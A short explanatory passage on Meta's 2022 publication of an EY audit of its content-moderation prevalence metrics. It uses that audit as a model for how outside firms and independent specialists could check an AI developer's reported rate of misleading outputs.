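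Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, arranged an outside audit of its moderation figures before these rules took effect. In 2022 it published an assessment by the accounting firm EY of metrics from the last quarter of 2021. One metric was prevalence, the share of content views that were of material that broke Meta's rules. Meta estimates this share by having reviewers label a sample of views, much as an auditor would estimate a misled rate from a sample of outputs.

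EY concluded that Meta had stated the metrics fairly according to criteria that Meta had chosen. The audit shows that an outside firm can check a rate calculated from private records without publishing them, but EY did not independently judge what should count as harmful. For a misled rate, an accounting firm could check the sample, the controls and the arithmetic in the same way, and specialists whom the developer had not chosen could supply the reference grades.
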